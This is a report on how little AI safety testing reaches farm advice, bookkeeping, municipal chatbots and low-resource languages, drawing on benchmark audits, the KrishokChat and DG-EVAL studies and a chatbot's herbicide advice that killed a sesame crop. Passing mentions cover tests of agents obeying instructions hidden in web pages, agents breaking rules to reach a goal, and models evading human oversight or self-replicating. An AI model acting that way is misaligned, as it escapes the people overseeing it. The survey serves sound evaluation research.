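# Gaps in AI safety testing for farming, bookkeeping, municipal services and low-resource languages

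## What is a gap in safety testing, and which uses of AI may fall into one?

AI safety testing means checking whether an AI system causes harm, helps someone cause it, or fails to prevent it. Companies, government institutes and academics run such tests, mostly on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and power chatbots. People use the same models to advise farmers, keep small firms' books, answer questions about local government, and serve speakers of languages with little digital text. Safety testing may seldom reach these uses, though that judgment depends partly on what counts as a safety test and how much testing is enough.

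### A spraying plan for sesame

In the summer of 2026, a farmer surnamed Wu in the Chinese city of Chuzhou asked the chatbot Doubao for a complete plan to clear weeds and insects from his sesame by drone. The plan included fomesafen, a herbicide for soybeans. Wu sprayed it, and 150 mu (about 10 hectares) of sesame withered overnight, according to Sina's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026). TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported that he had not checked the advice with anyone. He had some reason to trust the chatbot, because its advice had worked for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*.

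What would a tester have to check to know in advance that an answer like this is safe? At least these things:

- whether the law and the label allow that chemical on that crop, in that region
- whether the dose, the dilution, the timing and any mixture of products are right
- whether the answer includes the precautions that keep the person spraying from poisoning himself
- whether the chatbot replies with a question when the farmer has left out the crop or its growth stage, and declines when the request is unsafe
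- whether all of this still works when the farmer writes as farmers do, briefly and in dialect
- what the farmer then does with the answer

Most of this list comes from people who build or test farm chatbots. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the review process at Digital Green, the organisation behind the chatbot Farmer.Chat. Its reviewers reject any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or omits required safety instructions. They also need local experts, because the right advice on rice pests depends on local pests and rules, which differ between Bihar, India, and western Kenya. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) says a farm model should also never offer off-label doses, unclear mixtures or confident diagnoses from text alone. For AI evaluation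 in general, *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends writing down the setting and the concerns of the people in it before choosing a metric.

### When the wrong answer is the harm

A *safety evaluation* tests whether an AI model or system causes harm or fails to prevent it. A *capability test* measures how much the model can do. Either can be a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

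Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and distinguished capability tests, which describe a model, from safety tests, which involve a judgment about it. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but a safety test may rank it lower because it could help design a weapon that was far beyond GPT-2's abilities. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most safety evaluations into tests of "capabilities" (what a model can do) and "propensities" (how it tends to behave). A test of whether a model can assist a chemical attack measures a capability, but it counts as a safety evaluation because that capability could lead to harm.

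When a user wants to cause harm with a weapon, the safe response is to refuse. Wu, however, wanted his sesame to live and needed a correct answer. A refusal would have saved that particular crop, but a chatbot that refuses every pesticide question gives farmers no help with weeds. A test of whether a model answers herbicide questions correctly is therefore both a capability test and a safety evaluation.

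Some safety researchers would be suspicious of merging safety with capability in this way. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, and warned that developers can pass off ordinary progress as safety progress. In farming, though, greater capability can bring a real safety benefit, because fewer fields die if a more capable model gets more doses right. General progress may therefore fix part of the problem without farm-specific tests, which is a reason not to worry too much about the lack of them.

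A benchmark can close only part of a gap in safety testing. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) introduced a Bengali farming benchmark, built from 284 official publications and released in June 2026. An answer to one of its treatment questions is correct only if the chemical, dose and unit match the source, and a chemical that the source does not support counts as a hallucination. Answering from memory, Gemini-2.5-FL was correct on 43.64% of these questions and hallucinated on 15.90%. LLaMA-3.1-8B was correct on 12.43% and hallucinated on only 1.73%, because it mostly avoided answering. Across the five models tested without extra training (the other three were Gemma-4-26B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-2.5-7B), those with more correct answers also hallucinated more chemicals, without exception. Which model is safest depends on how much harm a farmer suffers when a model doesn't answer, and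 accuracy scores don't measure that.

The team also trained a small model of its own on the benchmark's training data. It beat all five on general farming knowledge, but an exploratory analysis found that the training had made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A knowledge test alone would have recorded only the gain. (None of these is a leading model of late 2026, so the percentages themselves may well have improved.)

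### Model and system, developer and deployer

Wu was using a finished product. A *system* is a model together with everything around it: the documents it retrieves, its operator's instructions, the filters, and any person who checks the output. Testing the model alone can make the system seem safer or less safe than it is.

KrishokChat shows how large the difference can be. Reza and colleagues asked each model the treatment questions twice, once from memory and once with the correct source passage supplied. The passage cut Gemini-2.5-FL's rate of invented chemicals from 15.90% to 4.91%, but raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 1.73% to 5.49% as the previously evasive model began giving definite answers. A real service has to find the right passage first, so this is still not a test of a system, and the team treats its with-passage scores as an upper bound. At Digital Green, a second model that rewrites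 the retrieved facts for farmers and adds precautions raised a safety score from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5, without changing the underlying agronomy.

Li, Yuan and Ofori (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, went further toward testing the whole arrangement. They ran a crop-protection system for Ghana on 1,240 simulated field queries and assessed its compliance with safety policy, helpfulness, delay and the workload for supervising experts. They then surveyed 30 extension officers (the public advisers who visit farms) and 36 farmers. Delay matters because even a safe answer can arrive too late to protect the crop if it waits days for an expert's approval.

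Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, draw on a long-standing lesson from safety engineering: checking components one by one does not work for complex systems in which people and software interact freely. They consider capability tests necessary but insufficient. *R-BED* (2026) applies the same lesson to AI that can take actions, where a model that behaves acceptably in isolation can exceed its authority once someone connects it to tools, permissions and untrusted inputs. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 took human interaction with the AI into account.

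This testing could fall to the *developer*, the organisation that trains the model, or the *deployer*, which builds it into a service or puts it to use. The Chinese company ByteDance is both for Doubao. When Digital Green adapts OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to answer farmers, the relevant knowledge is split between two organisations. OpenAI can test its model at length without ever seeing a planting calendar for Bihar, while Digital Green employs agronomists who know the calendar. A three-person accounting firm or a small town that buys a chatbot may have neither kind of expertise, and *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even most teams developing AI lack dedicated safety specialists. The developer and the deployer might each easily assume that the other has done the testing.

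### Measuring coverage

To say that a field gets too little testing, one needs something to compare the testing with. An obvious candidate is *exposure*: how much people use AI in that field, counted in users, queries or decisions. The field itself, such as crop advice or bookkeeping, is a *deployment domain*. The *coverage ratio* is then

**coverage ratio = domain's share of testing ÷ domain's share of exposure**

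In an example with invented numbers, 5 of the world's 500 safety tests concern farming, while farmers send 4 million of every 100 million queries. The ratio is 1% ÷ 4% = 0.25, so farming gets a quarter of the testing that its share of queries would suggest. If farmers ask many questions each and make up only 2% of users, measuring use by users instead of queries doubles the ratio to 0.5, even though farmers' actual use and the number of tests are the same.

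Medicine has a similar measure. The participation-to-prevalence ratio divides a group's share of the participants in a trial by its share of the people with the disease. In *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, a value below 0.8 means that the trial under-represents the group, and a value above 1.2 means that it over-represents it. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, compared women's share of enrolment with their share of patients in 191 trial cohorts behind US drug approvals. Women's share of enrolment matched or exceeded their share of patients in 67% of the cohorts, and the shortfalls clustered in areas such as heart disease. This result is surprising after decades of complaints that trials neglect women, and a coverage ratio for AI could produce similar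 surprises.

Zaaijer and Groen also caution that prevalence figures depend on who gets diagnosed. Exposure figures have the same weakness, especially for languages. If a chatbot works badly in someone's language, that person will use it less, so the language's share of exposure will shrink and its coverage ratio will look better.

The ratio also leaves out severity. Engineers usually treat risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, but 79% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. They also calculated that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk after accounting for how often dangerous prompts occur in real use. A ratio well below 1 may be appropriate for a domain whose mistakes cost a few dollars, and a ratio of 100 may be appropriate for a rarely used capability that could contribute to mass deaths.

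It is also unclear what counts as one test. KrishokChat could be counted as one benchmark or as 85,979 questions. Its 11,224 treatment questions come from 1,440 base items, reworded for different dialects and kinds of farmer. One careful trial with real farmers might be worth more than a thousand such rewordings. The ratio also doesn't account for *transfer*, which is when safe behaviour in tested conditions carries over to untested ones. If safe behaviour transfers well, AI may be safe to use in a domain that has no tests of its own.

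A *coverage gap* is a domain, or a group of users, where testing is too thin to show whether a system is safe. A low ratio alone does not establish one. Weidinger and colleagues, who use the term for kinds of harm, note that nobody can assess a risk where no evaluation exists, which is different from knowing that the risk is high. They also found that gaps can remain even where there are many tests. Of 83 evaluations of unfair or offensive portrayals of social groups, many looked only at binary gender or skin colour.

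A small test can miss a failure rate that matters when a service is widely used. On 200 pesticide questions, Singh and colleagues found that about six answers from unmodified models contradicted the experts' facts, compared with about three from their own tuned system. They rightly call the result preliminary. Even a perfect score on 200 representative questions would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of questions). A service that answers a million pesticide questions could then give anywhere from zero to 15,000 bad answers.

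### Four unglamorous uses

Farming is the largest of these uses. Singh and colleagues report that the world has over 500 million smallholder farmers, with more than a thousand per extension worker in many developing regions. Farmer.Chat alone has handled over 1.5 million queries. Bookkeeping covers sorting expenses, invoices and tax entries for firms too small to employ an accountant, where a mistake may lead to a fine a year later. Municipal services include chatbots on city websites that explain permits, benefits and local rules. A resident who gets the wrong deadline from one can lose a payment. In all three, as in the sesame example, the typical harm is a plausible wrong answer to an honest question.

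Such uses are commercially unglamorous because each user brings in little revenue, the press rarely covers them, and the customers have little bargaining power. A sesame farmer, unlike a bank, can't demand test results from a developer before signing a contract. The description fits imperfectly, since English-language technology news did cover Wu's field, and whether any of these features affects what developers test is a separate question.

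Low-resource languages differ from the other three categories because they can overlap with any of them. A *low-resource language* has little digital text and few datasets, however many people speak it. Bengali has more than 230 million speakers but still lacks many of the test sets that exist for English. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* warns that a model can behave safely in English and break the same rules in a less-resourced language. A Bengali-speaking farmer can therefore face two gaps at once. If a model gives the wrong dose in Bengali, the cause may be poor knowledge of farming or poor Bengali, and only asking the same question in English would help to tell which.

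### Three claims that people run together

"Nobody tests AI for farmers" can mean that AI is untested in farming, that it is unsafe there, or that testers are focusing on the wrong areas. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Bengali, Indian and Ghanaian studies have tested AI for farming, so it is not literally *untested*. The more serious claim is that the tests are too few, too small or too far from real use, which readers can check by examining them.

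Showing that a use of AI is *unsafe* requires failure rates and something to compare them with. Wu's sesame case proves that serious harm can happen, but not how often it does. The right comparison is with what farmers would do without the chatbot. Reza and colleagues report that Bangladesh's public advisers cannot meet demand, so the alternative to a flawed chatbot may be a guess. A well-tested domain can also be unsafe if tests keep finding dangerous errors that nobody fixes.

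The claim that testing effort is *misallocated* is the hardest to establish. It depends on how bad the harms are in each domain, what another test would cost, how well safe behaviour transfers between domains, and whether anyone would act on the result. Someone could agree that crop advice gets little testing and sometimes kills crops, yet still want the next test to be about biological weapons. It would also be consistent to expect crop advice to turn out fairly safe and want it tested anyway, because several hundred million farmers may come to depend on it.

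## Does safety testing follow where AI models are used?

Researchers who audit AI safety testing mostly sort the tests by type of risk, by method or by who ran them. They rarely sort them by field of use, so coverage ratios for fields such as farming and bookkeeping are not readily available. The nearest substitute is a count of capability tests by occupation. Software has the best data, and its share of tests roughly matches its share of use. Outside software the evidence is thin, but it gives little support to the idea that tests go to prominent, well-paid fields rather than humbler ones.

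### What the audits of safety testing counted

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most rely on pass/fail rates. They also classified the risks the benchmarks cover. In 170 of them (81%), researchers decide in advance what might go wrong, write prompts to trigger it, and count the failures. Another 33 are designed to find new variants of a familiar risk, for instance by having software rewrite attack prompts until one works. Five test for long-known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems, and only two can detect dangers nobody had foreseen.

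A test of predefined risks would be quite useful for a farm chatbot. An agronomist could have predicted that a chatbot might recommend a soybean herbicide for sesame, and a few dozen questions might have been enough to expose the problem, but someone with that knowledge has to write them. Models also have the long-known weakness of getting worse when their inputs differ from the text they learned from, and a farmer's short message in dialect may differ a lot.

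More worryingly, only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish minor harm from serious harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. A pass/fail test of farm advice would give the same weight to a planting date that is a week late and a pesticide mixture that poisons the person spraying it. Only 72 of the benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out, so a town that chooses a chatbot by its safety scores often can't tell whether those scores are relevant to the questions its residents ask.

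Tests of AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems as well as write answers, have multiplied since 2023. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of them and compares their coverage across ten categories of risk. One category is harmless tasks that an agent carries out incorrectly, such as by sending money to the wrong account. A bookkeeping agent could easily make that mistake, so a test with no mention of bookkeeping may still cover some of its risks. Counting only the tests with "bookkeeping" in the title will therefore overestimate the gap.

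It is harder to know whether a good result on such a test carries over to other settings. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks and found that the rankings barely agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. The four benchmarks cover different risks (harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, and breaking rules to reach a goal), so close agreement would have been surprising. Still, if a model's rank on one kind of safety test is such a poor guide to its rank on another, a good general safety score is weak evidence that the model can be trusted with payroll.

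Coverage also depends on who does the testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored them from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

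Unequal performance comes closest to this report's four uses, since it can include speakers of poorly served languages. But the scores don't show whether anyone tests farm advice, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out products built on top of the models. They reasoned that such products need context-specific evaluations, which model developers often lack the knowledge to run. They also accepted outsiders' papers only after peer review, so a farming charity's unpublished test of its own chatbot would not have counted. The division of labour they found still fits what little is known about farming. The Bengali, Indian and Ghanaian tests described earlier all came from outside the big AI companies, and a search of those companies' release reports would have missed them.

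### The 4% figure and its denominator

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies, and 6% from six American universities, dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed AI, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. These often-quoted figures are easy to mistake for percentages of safety papers.

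The percentages are shares of all the generative-AI papers that these institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The counts are 67 out of 1,527 for the companies and 217 out of 3,578 for the universities. The team divided the credit for papers whose authors came from several institutions.

The same study allows a rough estimate for safety papers alone. Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of the corporate papers and 12% of the academic ones as safety and reliability research, or roughly 670 papers in total. They also reported the share of papers on each high-stakes issue that were safety research, such as 26% for medicine, 18% for finance and 55% for accuracy. Multiplying each issue's paper count by that share and adding the results gives about 113 safety papers on high-stakes issues, or one safety paper in six. Some papers fall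 under two issues, so the true figure is probably a little lower. One in six may still be too few, but it is much less alarming than 4%.

The team identified the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would have missed a paper about wrong drug doses that used none of them. The search had no keywords for farming or local government, and could have found bookkeeping papers only where an abstract mentioned finance. The study therefore can't show whether researchers neglect farmers more than they neglect patients.

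Strauss and colleagues had two AI models classify the testing and evaluation papers, and only about 15–35% dealt substantively with what happens after a model is released. The proportion was similar for companies and universities, so academics aren't obviously filling that gap.

### What the large developers promise to test

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the level of capability that will trigger extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

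These frameworks concern *severe risk*, meaning mass death or very large economic damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

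Ten hectares of dead sesame fall far below either threshold. A wrong answer that a popular chatbot gives repeatedly is harder to classify. If a million farmers each lost $1,000 to the same bad advice, the total loss would be $1 billion, but it isn't obvious that this would count as a single incident, because the definitions are designed for one disaster rather than many small losses.

According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers severe, EU-wide threats to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. The Code lists capabilities for developers to consider, such as helping with weapons, evading human oversight and self-replicating. It also lists harmful tendencies, including making things up and performing unreliably. A developer could in principle test for both of these on herbicide labels or tax forms, but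 the list is organised by what the model does and doesn't refer to who is using it.

Neither audit of developers' publications can show how often this happens. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, and Reuel and colleagues scored release reports only on their seven topics. A system card could therefore contain a bookkeeping test without affecting either result.

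### The severe risks that public benchmarks miss

Prandi and colleagues found few questions about dramatic risks in public benchmarks, though we would expect many if testers concentrated on those risks at the expense of everyday ones. They had a language model label each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities or tendencies from the EU code that it tests. They checked the labels against human judgments on a sample of 597 questions.

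On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. By this count, public testing focuses heavily on the kinds of failure that killed Wu's sesame.

The choice of benchmarks greatly limits that conclusion. Most of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, and one of them, the exam collection MMLU, supplies 115,700 of the questions. The selection left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and all of the newer agent tests. The zeros therefore describe only these six benchmarks, not severe-risk testing as a whole, much of which happens privately.

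The apparent abundance of tests for everyday uses is just as misleading, because the same category covers tests for invented historical facts and tests for invented pesticide doses. Good performance on the first kind may carry over to the second, but a model can be accurate about history and still have very little knowledge of crops such as sesame.

So severe risks can look neglected in one audit and dominant in another. Reuel and colleagues, for example, reviewed but excluded joint reports from outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, because the evaluations concerned subjects such as biosecurity. None of the audits here combines the private developer tests, government tests, public benchmarks and small academic studies needed to compare the effort put into testing for bioweapons risks with the effort put into testing crop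 advice.

### How many tests per worker?

Counts by field of use are available only for tests of capability. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in 1,016 occupations and groups the occupations into 23 job families.

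The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the small benchmarks whole and sampled the large ones, usually taking about 300 tasks from each, which left 10,288. They gave GPT-5 each task description and the list of job categories, and asked which categories applied. A task could count under several categories, which brought the total to 19,179. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and agreement on the job categories was about 91%.

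An illustration in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* shows an instruction to review how a company has categorised its expenses, which the study classifies under office support as well as business and finance. This task is essentially bookkeeping, so capability benchmarks cover at least some of this work.

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, deeplearning.ai's summary of the study, gives the number of tests and jobs for three of the job families. The ratios in this table are based on those numbers and on the total number of American jobs, for which there are two possible figures.

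| Job family | Tests | US jobs | Tests per million jobs | Coverage ratio (154 million jobs) | Coverage ratio (68 million jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | 1,658 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | 175 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | 61 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of employment. At that share, 5.2 million computing workers would imply total employment of only 68 million, but American employers had about 154 million people on their payrolls in 2024. The smaller total may cover only the digital part of people's work, which the team measured separately, though that is a guess. The management figures also conflict. The paper's text gives management 1.4% of tests, but 676 tests would be 3.5% of the total. Using the lower share reduces management's ratio on the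 154 million base from 0.5 to 0.2.

None of this changes the order of the job families. Computing gets more than nine times as many tests per worker as office support, and about 27 times as many as management. The uncertainty matters most for office support, which includes bookkeeping clerks. Its share of testing is larger than its share of jobs on one total and smaller on the other, so the study doesn't prove that testers ignore clerical work.

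These benchmarks are also only a proxy for safety testing, because they measure whether an agent completes a task. In bookkeeping that overlaps with safety, but a completion score doesn't show whether the agent flagged a doubtful invoice or invented a number. Safety tests may also be spread quite differently across occupations. Nobody has run the same exercise on the 210 safety benchmarks, though it would take fairly little work.

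### Where farming disappears

The study's text doesn't discuss farming, but a proportionate number of tests can be estimated from job figures. American agricultural workers held about 831,900 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is around 0.5% of all jobs, so farming would need only about 104 of the 19,179 tests to reach a coverage ratio of 1.

Even this modest target is unreliable, because official counts of farm workers vary widely. The same figures include 546,800 crop, nursery and greenhouse labourers in 2025, while another Bureau of Labor Statistics table lists 195,350 in 2024. For the same number of tests, using the smaller count would make the coverage ratio for these labourers 2.8 times as high.

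American statisticians classify people who run farms as managers and use the farming job category mostly for hired labour. Wu, who decided what to spray and when, would count as a manager. A test of herbicide advice could therefore be listed under management, and a count of tests under "farming" could miss tests of the decisions that chatbots help with.

Using American jobs as the baseline causes the biggest distortion. The world's 500 million smallholder farmers outnumber US agricultural workers by about 600 to one. A hundred farming tests might be proportionate for the United States but very few for the world, particularly if they were all based on American crops and pesticide law and fluent English.

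Some benchmark designers may exclude farming before they start. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 long professional tasks covering 55 fields of work. This is an improvement on the 16 earlier benchmarks it reviewed, which had no tests in 13 of those fields. But its list of fields leaves out sectors whose core work isn't digital. That rule is sensible for testing agents that operate a computer, but it would exclude all of farming because farm work is mostly physical, even though farmers increasingly use their phones for advice on how to do it.

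Wang and colleagues included physical work in their list, and all 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the domain categories. That equals 13 out of 23, and each benchmark's individual score is also a whole number of twenty-thirds, which suggests that the score counts job families. If so, ten of the 23 families had no tests.

### Use gives a different answer from employment

The number of people in a job shows where AI might be used, but actual use can be very different. The gap is large for software. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, reports that software development accounted for nearly 50% of the tool actions AI agents took through the company's public API, while every other industry accounted for only a few percent.

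Computing and mathematics has 45% of the tests in Wang and colleagues' count. Dividing that by software development's 50% share of use gives a coverage ratio of about 0.9. The field therefore gets slightly less than its share of tests when measured by use, though it gets 13 times its share when measured by jobs. Some computing jobs don't involve software development, but the categories are close enough for a rough comparison. On this evidence, testing follows use closely, at least for the most common use.

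The figure may not be representative, because it comes from one company whose customers include many programmers. It also counts actions, and a single programming job may involve dozens as the agent opens files, edits code and reruns tests, while a farmer's question about aphids may involve none. If use were measured by people helped or decisions made, software's share could be much smaller and its coverage ratio correspondingly higher.

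Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Testers may go where the users are, but Sun and colleagues argue that once researchers have a widely used test with checkable answers, models improve quickly in that field and people often start using them there. If so, programmers use agents heavily because programming has had so many good tests, and farmers use them less partly because farming has had fewer. The low use would then make the lack of tests look proportionate, as it can with a language that a chatbot handles badly.

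People seem to be trying agents on a much wider range of work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (August 2026) examined "skills" on the programming site GitHub, which are files of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular task. It compared them with 17,951 task descriptions from 748 American occupations and found skills relating to nearly the full range. The contributors were mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, so a skill for crop planning may come from a programmer who gardens at home rather than a farmer. A skill suggests that somebody wants AI to do the task, but it is only weak evidence that the people who normally do that task are using AI.

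### The users that nobody counts

Much of the AI use that matters for this report happens through other companies' products. When Digital Green builds a farm chatbot on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's direct customer is Digital Green, and a survey of ChatGPT users would miss the farmers. It would also miss a bookkeeper whose accounting software includes a language model, or a resident who asks the town website about a parking permit. Many of these people may not know which company's model they are using.

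Published usage data have often left out business customers. Strauss and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using the company's own app but not its business customers. The later figures on tool use do include business customers, but knowing how often software calls a model reveals little about who asked the question or what they did with the answer.

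This makes it hard to say how large any gap is. Farmer.Chat's query count is public only because Digital Green chose to report it. If a commercial pesticide seller ran a chatbot ten times as popular and published no usage figures, farming's coverage ratio would look better than it is.

The hidden users may also have less protection. Strauss and colleagues note that a model reached through a developer's programming interface may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's own app, leaving the business that builds the product to add them. They found little or no published research on how many businesses do this, or how well.

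### Does prominence predict testing?

Strauss and colleagues found only nine corporate papers on medicine and nine on finance in more than five years, while the universities produced 53 and 36. Both fields have rich customers, strict regulators and obvious dangers, so they should be very well tested if prominence attracts testing. The study's keyword search certainly missed some papers, but even if it missed two out of three, the corporate total for each field would be under 2% of the companies' generative-AI research.

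The capability tests have a similar pattern. American managers together earn about $1.33 trillion a year, more than twice as much as computing workers, but their work has fewer than a tenth as many tests. Law firms have far more money and influence than sesame farmers, but these don't seem to have led to many legal benchmarks. Legal work is about 70% digital, yet it accounts for only 0.3% of the tests in Wang and colleagues' count. Sun and colleagues name finance and law among the economically central sectors where evaluations remain underdeveloped.

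Farming may still get less safety testing than medicine. Nine medical papers may be far too few for medicine and still be more than the same companies published on crops. A proper comparison would require searching the same set of papers for farming terms, dividing both counts by some measure of use, and allowing for the fact that a medical error can kill a patient. But most fields outside software seem to get little testing, even prominent ones like medicine.

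Safety testing may depend more on how prominent a risk is than on how prominent a field is. Large developers have committed in writing to test for bioweapons and cyberattack risks, but have made no comparable commitment on medical advice, tax or farming. A hospital and a farm would then be in much the same position, since both benefit if the model refuses to help a terrorist but have to find out for themselves whether it gets doses right.

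Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern in capability tests to convenience. Researchers favour tasks with clear instructions and answers they can check automatically. Software is ideal because a program can run the code and test whether it works. If they are right, bookkeeping has decent prospects, since a program can also check whether a ledger balances. This may partly explain why office support does better than management. Crop advice is harder to check because the right answer varies from place to place, and the only complete check is to wait and see what happens to the field.

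## How safe is AI advice to farmers, and who tests it?

More than a million people have used one AI farm adviser, but tests of AI farming advice are mostly small and recent. In these tests, models leave out much of what an expert would say and sometimes get a chemical or a dose wrong. Most of the tests cover models rather than the services farmers use, and results from the first large field trials are not yet available.

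### What farmers are using

Farmer.Chat has grown well past the 1.5 million queries in four countries that Singh and colleagues reported. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported over 1 million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil in February 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds Digital Green, reports more than 10 million queries in 15 languages. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports over 1 million users and over 3 million queries in India alone. That is about three queries per user, so many may have tried the app only briefly. All these figures come from Digital Green or its funder.

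India's government runs a chatbot called Kisan e-Mitra, which had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, according to *India's AI Agri-Revolution*. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* describes these as questions about benefit payments rather than crops. The government's biggest AI farm service texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers in 2025, so one bad forecast could mislead millions of people in the same week. Of the farmers surveyed, 31–52% changed their sowing or land preparation in response to the forecasts.

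Other services are smaller. Virtual Agronomist covers over 350,000 plots in seven African countries through WhatsApp, according to the World Bank piece. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes five pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

Some commercial products in rich countries are only indirectly involved in the decision to spray. *Tellia raises $5m* (Morrison, 2026) describes a voice assistant that turns farmers' phone calls into field records and is already used across 400,000 hectares. *Can AI help agricultural sales reps earn farmers’ trust?* (Holmes, 2026) covers Caspario, a French company whose software helps distributors' sales staff tailor their recommendations. A farmer may not know that AI shaped the salesperson's advice. Farmers everywhere can also ask a general chatbot, as Wu did, and none of these totals includes those who do.

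### How an answer does damage

Wu lost his sesame to a product meant for another crop. The right product can also damage a crop if the dose is wrong. Singh and colleagues give the example of the insecticide imidacloprid at 5 ml per litre of water instead of the correct 0.5 ml. Diseases can look alike, so it is easy to misdiagnose one from a short text message, and the farmer then pays to treat a problem the crop doesn't have. Even when the product, dose and diagnosis are right, an answer can leave out how long to stay out of the field after spraying, or recommend fertiliser at the wrong stage of growth.

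According to eTrade for all, most current services have an expert check the AI's answers before farmers see them. Farmer.Chat seems to check them afterwards. Rural Voice reports that local agronomists and vets regularly review the answers farmers receive and feed corrections back into the models. This should improve later answers, but it doesn't protect farmers who have already received bad ones.

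Correct advice can also be useless. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize with an app. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford.

The right answer depends on local pests, rules and planting seasons, as with rice in Bihar and western Kenya. Singh and colleagues found, however, that basic principles, such as the balance of nutrients a crop needs, carry over well between countries. The right answer also changes over time. Pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to chemicals can change within one to three years, and new crop varieties and shifting rainfall make other advice obsolete. A model trained on old manuals may recommend a product that is now illegal. Tests can also become outdated, and an old answer key can mark a correct, current answer as wrong.

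### Splitting an expert's answer into facts

Digital Green's test, DG-EVAL, is the most detailed attempt to measure how much of an expert's advice a model reproduces. It has five steps:

1. An expert corrects a model's draft reply to a real farmer's question.
2. A language model splits the corrected reply into single facts. Advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, becomes separate facts about the amount, the number of doses and each date. The average reply contains about nine facts.
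3. The model under test answers the same question, and the software splits that answer too.
4. The software pairs facts that mean the same thing. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days", but an instruction to apply urea "after transplanting" matches neither the dose nor the date.
5. The software flags contradictions, such as opposite instructions or doses that are far apart.

*Recall* is the share of the expert's facts that the model also gave. *Precision* is the share of the model's facts that match the expert's. The F1 score combines them:

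**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

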